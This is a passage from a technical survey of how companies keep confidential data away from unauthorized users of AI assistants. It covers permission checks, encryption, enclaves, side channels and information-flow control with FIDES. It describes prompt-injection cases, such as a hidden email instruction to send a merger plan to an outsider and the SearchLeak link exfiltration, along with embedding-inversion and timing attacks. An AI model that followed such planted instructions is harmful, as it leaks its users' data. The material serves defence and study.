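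*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants (customers or departments that share one system). In one design, the application searched the vectors, looked up the permissions separately and combined the results. In the other, a single query to a PostgreSQL database did all of this. Over 1,000 queries, the split design leaked another tenant's data 0.2% of the time and the single query never did. The single query was also faster. A search limited by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 1.77 in the split design.

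This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Budigi and Sirigiri produced the leaks by simulating bugs in the application's filter. The 0.2% reflects the bugs they chose and does not estimate how often real companies leak. It is also only two queries in 1,000, and a run of 1,000 queries without a leak is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues cite the result as evidence for row-level security, but the query Budigi and Sirigiri print contains the tenant and the permitted readers as ordinary search conditions, which a programmer has to write and could forget. The case for row-level security rests on its design, in which the database adds the condition itself.

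Row-level security can also leak data through response times. To save time, PostgreSQL sometimes searches all the rows and applies the rule only to the matches. The user never sees a hidden row, but the response time depends on whether any matched. Earlier researchers had used this difference to test whether a particular value existed. Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* that a user who can send many varied queries can reconstruct entire hidden rows. They also recovered terms from hidden documents in the search programs Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, whose ranking scores depend partly on documents that the user cannot open.

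PostgreSQL can apply the rule before it runs the user's query, but this often requires reading the whole table. Espiritu and Cash suggest partial remedies and conclude that filtering after the query is fundamentally flawed when users can send complex queries. An application that offers only a few fixed queries gives an attacker far fewer options. An assistant that turns any question into a database query has less of that protection, although the model's variable delays would probably make it harder to time queries precisely. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing attacks from their guarantee.

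Databases also need finer rules than document stores. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on the entity (the person or project the question is about), the business area, and the individual fields of a record. The payroll officer might be allowed to see a driver's pay but not the medical notes in the same record.

The system has to check permissions on entities early, because even a clarifying question can reveal restricted information. Suppose the employee asks about "Alder" and the assistant replies, "Do you mean the Alder Street warehouse or the purchase of Alder Haulage?" The assistant has revealed the merger before opening any document. *Beyond Document Retrieval* therefore requires the system to remove forbidden entities from the list of possible meanings before showing the list to the user.

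### Fixed rules and learned judgments

These checks all compare a user's rights with a label on the data, but many old files have no reliable label, and some documents mix open and confidential material. A tempting alternative is to describe each role in plain language and let a language model judge what people in that role may know.

Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ARBITER*. A language model judges whether the question suits the user's role, the search favours passages suited to that role, and the model then judges the answer before the user sees it. An administrator can change a role just by editing its description. They tested the system on 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons because they lacked public data on real companies, and treated each character class as a role. A wizard could ask about Fireball, for instance, but not about the healing spell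 Cure Wounds.

ARBITER handled 85% of 389 questions correctly with the best of four models. A static filter, which compared the user's role with the label on each spell, reached 91% with the same model. 261 of the questions should have been refused, so a system that refused everything would have scored 67%. The published error rates imply that ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and the static filter about 5. Both wrongly blocked roughly a quarter of the permitted questions.

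The static filter's errors came from the search and the model, not from comparing labels. It blocked some permitted questions because the search failed to find the right passage. It leaked information when the model, given no document, answered from what it had learned in training, which included the published rules of the game. No model has learned about an unannounced merger in training, so the test probably understates how well a static filter would protect the merger plan. Lorenzo and colleagues present their system as a supplement to conventional roles and say it is not yet ready for companies to deploy.

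*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar problem with databases. The study used Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions that a database can answer, and defined four roles for each database. One role could read everything, another only some tables, a third only some columns of each table, and the last very little. A model received a question and had to write a database query if the role permitted it, or refuse.

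The paper compares three designs. In the one-step design, a model read the policy and decided whether to allow the request while writing the query. In the two-step design, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. The third design used a model fine-tuned on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The table shows results for BIRD, which has the larger databases. These results are calculated from the published precision and recall. GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI model from 2024, and Mistral-7B is an openly available model.

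| Design | Forbidden requests let through | Refusals that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| One step, GPT-4o-mini | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| One step, with worked examples in the prompt | 27.4% | 15.8% |
| Two steps, GPT-4o-mini | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Two steps, with worked examples in the prompts | 37.7% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 19.3% | 43.8% |

Adding a few worked examples to the two-step design made its refusals more accurate, but the system also let through seven times as many forbidden requests. A company that adjusts such a system to wrongly refuse fewer requests may therefore make it leak more. The fine-tuned model did much better on Spider, the collection of databases it had trained on, where it let through 7.1% of forbidden requests and 6.4% of its refusals were mistaken. Some of what it learned about those databases evidently did not carry over to new ones.

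Every design performed worse on longer policies. Klisura and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error and equals 1 when there are none. The two-step design's score fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones. Newer models would probably do better, but real companies have messier policies than the ones in this study.

Klisura and colleagues used a conventional program to decide which answers were correct. For a user u, let T be the tables she may read and C(t) the columns she may read in table t. A query is permitted if every table it uses is in T and every column it uses from a table t is in C(t). The second model in the two-step design was meant to make this same check. A company can still use a language model to turn the employee's question into a query, then run the conventional program or let the database refuse the query if it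 isn't permitted. This is simpler and avoids the errors reported in the table.

A deterministic check, however, depends on correct labels. Liu and colleagues removed the labels from 12.5% of the documents in a system that treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The model then copied protected text verbatim in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. It is safer to refuse access to anything without a label by default, as the system tested by Arceo and Narsing does, but employees then lose access to harmless files until someone labels them. A language model could propose labels for a person to confirm. People could then see and correct its mistakes in a list, and an employee could not cause new ones by rewording a question.

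### Giving an agent only what the task needs

Data minimization applies the rule of least privilege to data. A program receives only the data its current task needs, even if the user is entitled to more. For the payroll officer's question about overtime, the database could have added up the costs and returned only two totals, so no salary would have reached the calculator or the assistant's saved notes.

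Letting the agent decide what data a task needs is flexible, but the agent may read a hostile email that leads it to request more. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a fixed gate that avoids this problem by never reading the request. The gate checks the user's role and relationship to the document against a policy whose author is accountable for it. The payroll officer might receive pay records only for the warehouses she is responsible for, however the request is worded.

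The paper acknowledges that the mechanism is old, but adds a strict separation between the model, which reasons about the question, and the gate, which decides who should receive a document. The drawback is that the gate doesn't take the question into account. It limits data by person but not by task, so it releases the same records for an overtime comparison as for a list of everyone's pay. A company can limit data by task if it gives the agent narrow tools, such as one that returns only overtime totals, but it then needs a new tool for each new kind of question.

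Minimization also fails if an agent uses its own permissions when it calls a tool. The payroll database then receives a request from the assistant, which is allowed to open everything, and cannot identify the employee behind it. Arceo and Narsing recommend passing the user's authorization with every call and checking permissions again at each turn of a conversation. If the board takes the director off the merger while she is using the assistant, passages from the plan may already be in the conversation, and the assistant can keep quoting them unless the application removes them.

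Group conversations need a stricter condition, because everyone in them sees the answer. If the director and the payroll officer question the assistant together, it should use only documents that both are allowed to read. Only the handbook qualifies, although between them they have access to all three documents.

These measures reduce what an attacker can steal through prompt injection, but the attacker can still go after whatever the agent has legitimately read.

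### What the user may read and what the model may read

A request involves two principals, the user who asks and the model that reads on her behalf. The application should release document d only if user u may read it, written U(u, d), and model m may process it, written M(m, d). Most retrieval systems check only U. Microsoft 365 Copilot checks both, and each check has failed recently.

The flaw described earlier, in which Copilot summarized emails despite their confidentiality labels, was a failure of M. It became known on 21 January 2026. According to ITPro, a coding error caused it, and the users had written the affected emails themselves.

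Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to anything new. This concerns U, which was true for all of these emails. Microsoft also said that Copilot is designed to exclude protected content and had not behaved as intended, which concedes that M failed. The difference matters in practice. For example, a summary of a confidential email may not carry the email's label, and the user can paste the summary into a document that many people read.

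Deterministic checks can fail, then, but this fault had a specific cause that engineers could find, and Microsoft sent a correction to customers worldwide.

In the opposite failure, oversharing, the software applies U correctly, but U itself is wrong because someone gave too many people access to a file. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch from December 2026 in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for next quarter. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan for her job ending in February. Microsoft lists oversharing among the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot, and it publishes instructions for cleaning up old permissions.

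Bargury, of the security firm Zenity, told John that companies had relied on inconvenience to deter curious people when they built their permission systems. With an agent, an employee like Brenda can come across secrets without looking for them.

Checking permissions before the search does not help when the permissions themselves are wrong. If someone saved a merger plan years ago in a folder open to all staff, the application can identify an employee and apply her rights correctly, and still show her the plan. The company has to correct the folder's permissions. Until then, it can bar the assistant from any folder that nobody has reviewed. Employees could still open the plan by hand, but they would have to know where to find it.

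## Encrypting data and restricting the keys

Folder permissions stop protecting the merger plan when someone copies it into an open folder. Encryption still protects the copy, because it turns readable text, called plaintext, into ciphertext that nobody can read without the right key. The company has to decide who gets a key. It must also know where the plaintext reappears, because a language model normally needs plaintext to work.

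### Files that carry their own rights

In Microsoft 365, a company can give the merger plan a sensitivity label that encrypts it and sets each reader's usage rights. The VIEW right lets a person open the file, and EXTRACT lets her copy text from it. According to Microsoft, Copilot can return text from an encrypted file only if the user has both rights. If the director has only VIEW, she can read the plan, but Copilot will not summarize it and can only give her a link. While the plan is open in Word, she cannot use Copilot there at all. The rule also covers files stored outside the company's Microsoft account, such as on a network share, while she has them open in an Office app.

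The company can therefore let a person read a file without letting the model read it. But removing EXTRACT also stops the director from copying a paragraph. To restrict only Copilot, the company can use a separate data loss prevention policy that blocks Copilot from summarizing files with a given label.

By default, an encrypting label lets Copilot use the content, because the permission level preselected for administrators includes EXTRACT. Of the two ready-made options for email, "Encrypt-Only" grants this right but "Do Not Forward" does not. Whoever encrypts a file always keeps every right to it, so Copilot can return the file to that person. Usage rights would therefore have done little to prevent the fault in which Copilot summarized confidential emails that users had written themselves.

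Microsoft lists several exceptions. Copilot in the Edge browser can use encrypted text from the active tab even if the user lacks EXTRACT, unless the company has set up data loss prevention in Edge. Channel Agent, an assistant for group discussions in Teams, checks the rights of the person who asks but not those of the others who will see the answer. In both cases the encryption is sound, but a program has already decrypted the text for a legitimate reader, and another program or person then sees it.

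A company can protect its most sensitive files with Double Key Encryption, which requires one key held by Microsoft and another held by the customer. Copilot cannot read these files, even when the user has one open. With ordinary usage rights, by contrast, the plan becomes readable in the director's app and, if she has EXTRACT, in the model's context on Microsoft's servers. Encryption no longer protects the text once it is in the context, so protecting it there requires control over where the data may go.

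Prompt injection can expose encrypted files if the assistant has the user's decryption rights. For example, an assistant with a director's rights could follow hidden instructions to open a merger plan. A narrower key limits the damage, since an assistant that can decrypt only this month's overtime records cannot open the plan.

### Attribute-based encryption on the payroll file

Usage rights depend on a service that checks each reader. Attribute-based encryption instead builds the access rule into the ciphertext, so no service has to check the reader when someone opens the file. Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters published the best-known form in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (2007). In their scheme, each key has attributes such as "payroll department", and each file has a policy that combines attributes with AND and OR.

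Suppose the company wants the payroll file to be readable only by people who work in payroll and have completed data-protection training. The mathematics uses a pairing, a function e that multiplies exponents: e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). Anyone can compute a pairing, but nobody knows a practical way to work out a from g^a when the numbers are very large. The secrets below are hidden as exponents in this way.

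1. **Setup.** The company's key authority picks a secret number α and publishes e(g, g)^α. Anyone can use the published value to encrypt files.
2. **Key issue.** The authority picks a new random number r for the payroll officer. One part of her key contains α + r. The other parts contain r, each tied to one of her attributes.
3. **Encryption.** The program that saves the payroll file picks a random number s and splits it into two shares, s₁ + s₂ = s. It ties s₁ to "payroll department" and s₂ to "trained", and locks the file with e(g, g)^(αs).
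4. **Decryption.** The officer's attributes give her r·s₁ and r·s₂, which add up to rs. The first part of her key gives her (α + r)s. Subtracting rs leaves αs, which unlocks the file.

For example, let α = 7, r = 3 and s = 9, with shares 4 and 5. The officer's attributes give her 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15, which add up to 27. The first part of her key gives (7 + 3) × 9 = 90. She subtracts 27 and gets 63, which is 7 × 9, the number that unlocks the file.

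The random number r stops people from pooling their keys. Imagine a payroll clerk who has not done the training and a warehouse employee who has. Between them they have both attributes. If the clerk's r is 3 and the warehouse employee's is 2, their attributes give 12 and 10, which add up to 22. The clerk then gets 90 − 22 = 68, and the file stays locked. (The full scheme has a second secret that holds the parts of a key together. In practice it also encrypts only a short conventional key, which in turn encrypts the file.)

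This encryption hides the payroll file from everyone whose attributes do not satisfy the policy, including the firm that stores it. The key authority is an exception, because it knows α and can make a key for any file. The machine that decrypts the file holds the plaintext, so if the assistant uses the officer's key on a provider's server, the provider can read the file.

Revoking access is harder with keys than with a permission check. When the officer moves to another department, her old key still works on any copy she can get, because nobody checks it when she uses it. The company has to encrypt the file again under a new policy, or issue keys with an attribute such as "October 2026" so that they expire. Neither measure affects what she has already read or what the assistant has saved to its memory.

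### Releasing a key only to a known program

An enclave lets a company use a provider's computer without trusting the people who run it. Suppose the assistant runs in one and needs the payroll key. The processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program loaded into the enclave. The company's key server sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash and a public key created inside the enclave, producing an attestation. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the hash belongs to an approved program. It then encrypts the payroll key so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old attestation.

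The payroll file becomes readable inside the enclave, where the provider's operating system and administrators should be unable to see it.

*Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how Apple applies the idea to whole servers, which handle requests too demanding for a phone. The phone checks that particular servers are running software Apple has recorded in a public log, then encrypts the request for those servers. Apple says that the servers delete each request after answering it and that its staff cannot log in and view it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who controls one server cannot easily steer a chosen person's requests to it. Outside researchers can inspect the published software, but they still have to trust Apple's hardware.

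Enclaves reduce speed only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that the protected mode of Nvidia's chips slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

An attestation shows which program is running, but the company still has to establish that the program is safe. For example, an approved assistant could run inside a genuine enclave and still write salaries to an unprotected log.

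The hardware is also vulnerable to physical attack. In 2025, De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues showed in *Battering RAM* that a device costing about 50 dollars, placed between the processor and its memory, could break protections on Intel and AMD servers. In *TEE.fail*, published the same year, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to extract the keys that sign attestations from newer servers. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave and collect decryption keys from companies that trust it.

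Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. But a server's operators have the easiest physical access to it, and keeping data from them is a common reason to pay for an enclave. The attacks require someone to install hardware in the machine, so an enclave still protects data from an intruder who breaks in over the network or an administrator working remotely. Neither study tested Apple's servers.

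### Computing on ciphertext

With homomorphic encryption, a server can calculate with data that it never decrypts. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheme that does this. A simplified version encrypts single digits. The secret key is a number p, here 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the client multiplies p by a random number, adds a small random multiple of 10, and adds the digit. To decrypt, the client divides the encrypted number by p and takes the last digit of the remainder.

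The digit 2 might become 5 × 1,001 + 10 + 2 = 5,017, and the digit 3 might become 7 × 1,001 + 20 + 3 = 7,030. The server knows only these two results. It adds them and gets 12,047, which leaves a remainder of 35 when the client divides by 1,001, so the sum is 5. It multiplies them and gets 35,269,510, which leaves 276, so the product is 6. Both are correct, and the server never learned the digits. (Real schemes use far larger numbers, since anyone could break this one.)

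The remainders grow with each operation, from 12 and 23 to 276 in one multiplication. If the server now multiplies by an encrypted 1 whose remainder is 11, the new remainder should be 3,036. That is larger than p, so the client finds 33 instead and reads the answer as 3 rather than 6. Before this happens, the server has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. It runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same value with a smaller remainder.

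Most work on encrypted language models uses the CKKS scheme, which encrypts thousands of approximate numbers together. Most of the computing time goes to bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext so that it can be multiplied further. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which a refreshed ciphertext allows 13 successive multiplications and each refresh takes 0.37 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a processor made for AI. The system needs 1,072 refreshes to produce one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, down from 11,751 before optimization.

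A model also uses exponentials, divisions and square roots, which CKKS cannot compute directly. Programmers replace each with a polynomial that approximates it over the range of expected values. A wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial and hence more multiplications, as Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. A few unusually large values inside the model can therefore slow down the whole calculation. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduce these values by placing fixed tokens before the prompt and by rotating the model's internal coordinates, which spreads one large value over many positions.

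*ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second encryption scheme, which works on single numbers, for some operations. One is the division in softmax, the step that turns a model's raw scores into proportions. For 1,024 scores, softmax took 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone and 22.2 seconds with both schemes. In an unencrypted simulation, the approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.4% on average across four models.

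Dividing the work among several processors also saves time. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans this division automatically. On eight RTX PRO 6000 processors, Llama-3-8B took 21.6 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, close to the 20 seconds the paper cites for an earlier system with a specialized design. The systems in the table encrypt different things, and their timings cover different parts of the job.

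| Source | Model | Work timed | Processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 encrypted tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Writing one token, after a prompt with 128 of 4,096 tokens encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s |
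| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Writing one token | One A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 min |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Writing one token, chosen under encryption | One H100 | 544 s |

A 100-token answer (about 75 words) would take 55 minutes at the speed of Park and colleagues and nearly nine hours at the best speed of Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues estimated their totals from the timings of separate parts. Park and colleagues save time by leaving most of the prompt unencrypted. That suits a client with a secret question about a public document, but the company needs to keep its documents secret.

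Kanpak and Unat report slower speeds, but their client can go offline. In earlier systems, the client has to decrypt the model's scores after every token, choose the next token and send it back encrypted. Producing 16 tokens this way with GPT-2 small kept the client online for 4.72 hours and saved the server only 2.2% of its work per token. When the server chose the tokens itself, some of its choices differed from the ordinary model's.

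Progress has been quick. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 295 seconds to read 128 tokens on eight H100s, and You and colleagues need less than a tenth of that. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, still estimate that encrypted models run about ten thousand times slower than ordinary ones, and consider the method impractical for many uses in which a person is waiting. Most of these researchers work for Duality Technologies, which sells this kind of encryption, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Only 20% of the systems they surveyed ran a standard model without changes and encrypted the whole prompt.

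### Hiding data from the host and keeping them out of the answer

If f is the model, x the text it receives and Enc and Dec are encryption and decryption, a homomorphic scheme guarantees, apart from small rounding errors, that

Dec(f applied to Enc(x)) = f(x).

The client therefore gets the same answer an ordinary model would give. If the application puts the payroll file in the encrypted context and the employee asks what her manager earns, the server computes an encrypted answer that it cannot read. The company's software decrypts the answer, and the employee reads the salary. Homomorphic encryption hides the payroll file from the host but does not keep its contents out of the answer, so the application still has to check the employee's permissions before it assembles the prompt.

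Encryption can make leaks to users harder to catch, because the server cannot run an ordinary content filter on an answer it cannot read. The company has to decrypt the answers and filter them on its own machines, or run the filter under encryption too, which adds delay.

The protection against the host also has limits. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn from the data it handles. They do not cover a server that deliberately computes something else and returns a false answer. The server also learns the prompt's length and holds the model's weights in plaintext.

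In functional encryption, the key authority issues a key for one chosen function, and whoever uses the key on a ciphertext learns only the value of that function on the encrypted data. Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues published an efficient version for weighted sums in *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products* (2015).

Suppose three drivers worked 4, 6 and 5 hours of overtime, and the assistant should learn only the total. The authority has a secret number for each driver, here 2, 7 and 3. The payroll program picks a random number, say 10, multiplies each secret by it, and adds the hours:

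- 4 + 10 × 2 = 24
- 6 + 10 × 7 = 76
- 5 + 10 × 3 = 35

For the total, the authority issues the key 2 + 7 + 3 = 12. The assistant adds the three encrypted numbers to get 135, subtracts 10 × 12, and obtains 15. It cannot work out any one driver's hours, because it has only the sum of the secrets. (The real scheme hides the random number and the encrypted hours as exponents, and the assistant works with them in that form.)

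The authority has to consider its keys together, because keys that are harmless alone can reveal a protected fact when combined. If it also issues the key 2 + 7 = 9 for the first two drivers' total, the assistant can compute that total as 24 + 76 − 90 = 10. It can then subtract 10 from 15 and learn that the third driver worked 5 hours.

Cryptographers know in theory how to build functional encryption for any function, but these constructions are far too slow for a language model. Functional encryption also protects data only when someone can choose a narrow function in advance. If the function were "answer any question about the payroll file", anyone with its key could learn every salary by asking for them one at a time.

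| Technique | Who cannot read the payroll file | Where the file or result becomes readable | Can a salary reach the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rights | Readers without the right | The user's app and, with EXTRACT, the model's context | Yes |
| Attribute-based encryption | Anyone whose key does not fit the policy | The machine that uses the key | Yes |
| Enclave with attested key release | The host | Inside the enclave | Yes |
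| Homomorphic encryption | The host | The client's machine, where the answer is decrypted | Yes |
| Functional encryption | Holders of keys for a single function | Only the function's result becomes readable | Only if the function reveals it |

### Why vector search resists encryption

A document store for RAG contains embeddings as well as documents, and a company that encrypts only the documents leaves much of their content exposed. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues describe a program that guesses the text behind an embedding, computes the embedding of its guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess. After several rounds, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word.

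These were short texts, and the researchers had trained their program for the particular embedding model. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) later recovered much of the meaning of texts without training a separate program for each embedding model. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had only the embeddings, without access to the model that had produced them. They translated the embeddings into those of a model they knew, and could then infer what the documents were about, though not their exact wording. Embeddings should therefore get the same protection as the documents.

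Ordinary encryption would protect the stored vectors, but it would also prevent similarity search, because it turns two similar vectors into unrelated strings. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of privacy in RAG, that protecting stored data affects every later step, and that a system may have to apply the protection later if the search needs the sensitive details.

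One way to search encrypted vectors is to decrypt them for the search, preferably inside an enclave so that they are readable only there. Another is to compute the similarities under homomorphic encryption. This hides from the server which passages score well, so the server has to process all of them and cannot use the indexes that make an ordinary search fast.

A method that needs less computation disguises the vectors but preserves the distances between them, for example by applying the same secret rotation to all of them. Search works as before, but an intruder who knows some of the original vectors can use the distances to recover others. With two-coordinate vectors, he might know that three handbook passages lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) and recognize their rotated versions in the store. He measures the distances from these to a rotated passage from the merger plan and gets 5, 3 and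 4. Only the point (4, 3) fits, so he has recovered the passage's original vector and can try to turn it back into text.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the intruder needs correspondingly more known passages, but a staff handbook and a few public web pages might supply them. Adding random noise to the distances makes both the attack and the search less accurate.

Even perfect encryption of the store would not stop someone from extracting its contents through the assistant. To answer a question, the system has to search the store and decrypt the passages it finds, and it does the same for an attacker logged in as an ordinary user. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 16 of the 64 attack studies it reviewed as attempts to infer or recover protected knowledge. Many of these attacks use only questions.

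### What message sizes and timing reveal

Almost all assistants encrypt their traffic, so someone watching the network cannot read the conversation. The watcher can still see how large each message is and when it arrives. Many assistants send their answers a few tokens at a time, and a longer word produces a slightly larger message.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much these patterns disclose in *Whisper Leak* (2025). They trained a program on the encrypted traffic of 28 language models to recognize conversations about the legality of money laundering. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic, the program would, for many of the models, find 5% to 20% of those conversations without flagging any others.

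The program could not read the words, but it recognized a topic that the researchers had chosen beforehand. An internet provider or a government could use such a program to identify people who ask about a forbidden subject. A competitor watching the company's network might learn that its directors had begun asking about mergers. An enclave does not prevent this, because the patterns are visible after the answer has left it.

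Providers can add random padding to each message, send several tokens together, or insert dummy messages. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three and found that each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral added protections of this kind after the researchers warned them.

Kanpak and Unat's encrypted system avoids this leak because the client sets the answer's length beforehand and the server performs the same operations whatever the prompt contains. An ordinary assistant could come close to this protection by padding every answer to the same length and sending it all at once after a fixed delay, but users would then wait as long for a one-word reply as for a full page.

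## Tracking where data flow after the model has read them

Encryption and permission checks protect the merger plan until an authorized reader's assistant opens it. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw that let data leak after that point. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that three bugs in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search could together have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after a user clicked once on a crafted link to a genuine microsoft.com address. According to Collab365's *SearchLeak puts Copilot review habits under new pressure*, the link could make Copilot search whatever the user was allowed to read and send selected results out in a request for an image. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it before Varonis disclosed it.

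Copilot searched only data that the user was allowed to open, so a check on read permissions would have found nothing wrong. Information-flow control (IFC) adds a second check. A program labels each piece of data, carries the label over when the data are copied or combined, and blocks any action that would send the data somewhere the label forbids.

### Labels and joins

In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for military computers that held both secret and unclassified files. A program could not read data above its own clearance. It also could not write to files below that level, because it might copy secrets into them. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave such rules a general mathematical form. In 1977 K. J. Biba reversed Bell and LaPadula's rules to protect integrity, so that untrustworthy data could not influence trustworthy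 data.

In common notation, x ⊑ y means that data labeled x may flow to a place labeled y. The join of two labels, written x ⊔ y, is the least restrictive label to which both may flow. Anything derived from two sources gets the join of their labels. A lattice is a set of labels, ordered this way, in which every pair has a join and a greatest lower bound.

The simplest lattice for confidentiality has two labels, public and secret, and their join is secret. A company usually needs to name the permitted readers, so its labels are sets of people. Suppose A, B and C may read a lawyer's memo, and B, C and D may read a budget. A summary of both may go only to people who may read both:

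{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

An integrity label can also be a set of people, namely everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union, because anyone who could alter either source could have influenced the summary. Most systems for language models use only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

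In the imaginary company, only the director may receive text based on both the handbook and the merger plan. If the assistant uses the payroll file and the merger plan to estimate the merged company's wage bill, the permitted readers are {payroll officer} ∩ {director}, which is empty. Nobody may see the estimate unless an authorized person releases it.

### FIDES, step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies these labels to an agent. FIDES divides the agent into a planner, which uses a language model to choose the next action, and an ordinary program that carries out the action and tracks the labels.

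Suppose the director asks, "If any of this morning's emails requests a meeting about the depots, put it in my calendar." One email, from an attacker, contains a hidden instruction to send the merger plan to an outside address.

1. **The context gets a label.** At the start the context contains only the developer's instructions and the director's request. FIDES labels both as trusted and readable by everyone.
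2. **The tool labels its results.** The email tool marks the body of each email as untrusted, because outsiders can write to the director. It lists the sender and the recipients as the permitted readers.
3. **The context label changes with each new text.** If the emails entered the context, its label would become the join of its old label and theirs, which is untrusted. Everything the model wrote afterwards would carry that label, since nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced it.
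4. **The program checks each tool call against two policies.** Under the first, a consequential action, such as changing the calendar, must come from a trusted context and use trusted inputs. Under the second, if S is the set of people who may read the data and R the set of recipients, the program sends the data only if R ⊆ S.
5. **Restricted results go into variables.** With the emails in the context, the first policy would block the hidden instruction, but it would also block the calendar entry. FIDES therefore stores the text of each email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The context stays trusted. The planner can pass the name to a tool, and the program fills in the text.
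6. **An isolated model answers questions about the variables.** The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, whether any email requests a meeting. The answer goes into a new variable with the joined labels of everything the second model read.
7. **The program limits the form of the answer.** The planner has to know the answer before it can continue. It can require a yes or no, and the program then prevents the isolated model from writing anything else. The company's policy may let such an answer influence a trusted action, because it carries only one bit of untrusted information.

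After a "yes", the planner has the isolated model extract the date and names into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing its contents. The company has to allow untrusted details in a calendar entry. It can do this by applying the first policy to the choice of action rather than to every input.

The hidden instruction reaches only the isolated model, which cannot send anything. An attacker could still make that model report a meeting that nobody requested, or return an empty summary if the director had asked for one.

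The second policy alone does not stop an attacker from steering the agent, but it limits the damage, because data can go only to people who may already read them. The first policy alone lets the director deliberately send the merger plan to a new lawyer, but text in a stranger's email cannot make the agent send it. A company that applies both policies would stop the director from sending the plan until somebody adds the lawyer to the permitted readers.

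Whether FIDES would have stopped an attack like SearchLeak depends on how a company set it up. FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, so the company would need to mark a request that arrives through a link as untrusted. FIDES normally checks tool calls but not answers to the user. If displaying an answer makes the user's app fetch an image from an outside server, the answer can leak data, so the program has to check it too.

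### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 collection of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with 36 goals for attackers who plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner without checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and 20 against the best of AgentDojo's published statistical defences. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the ordinary planner.

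With FIDES's checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. In the cases they discounted across all the planners, the checks had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack had only altered some text. The result therefore means that FIDES stopped every attack that would have broken its policies. The labels also favoured the defence, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

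The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary planner, checks off | Ordinary planner, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
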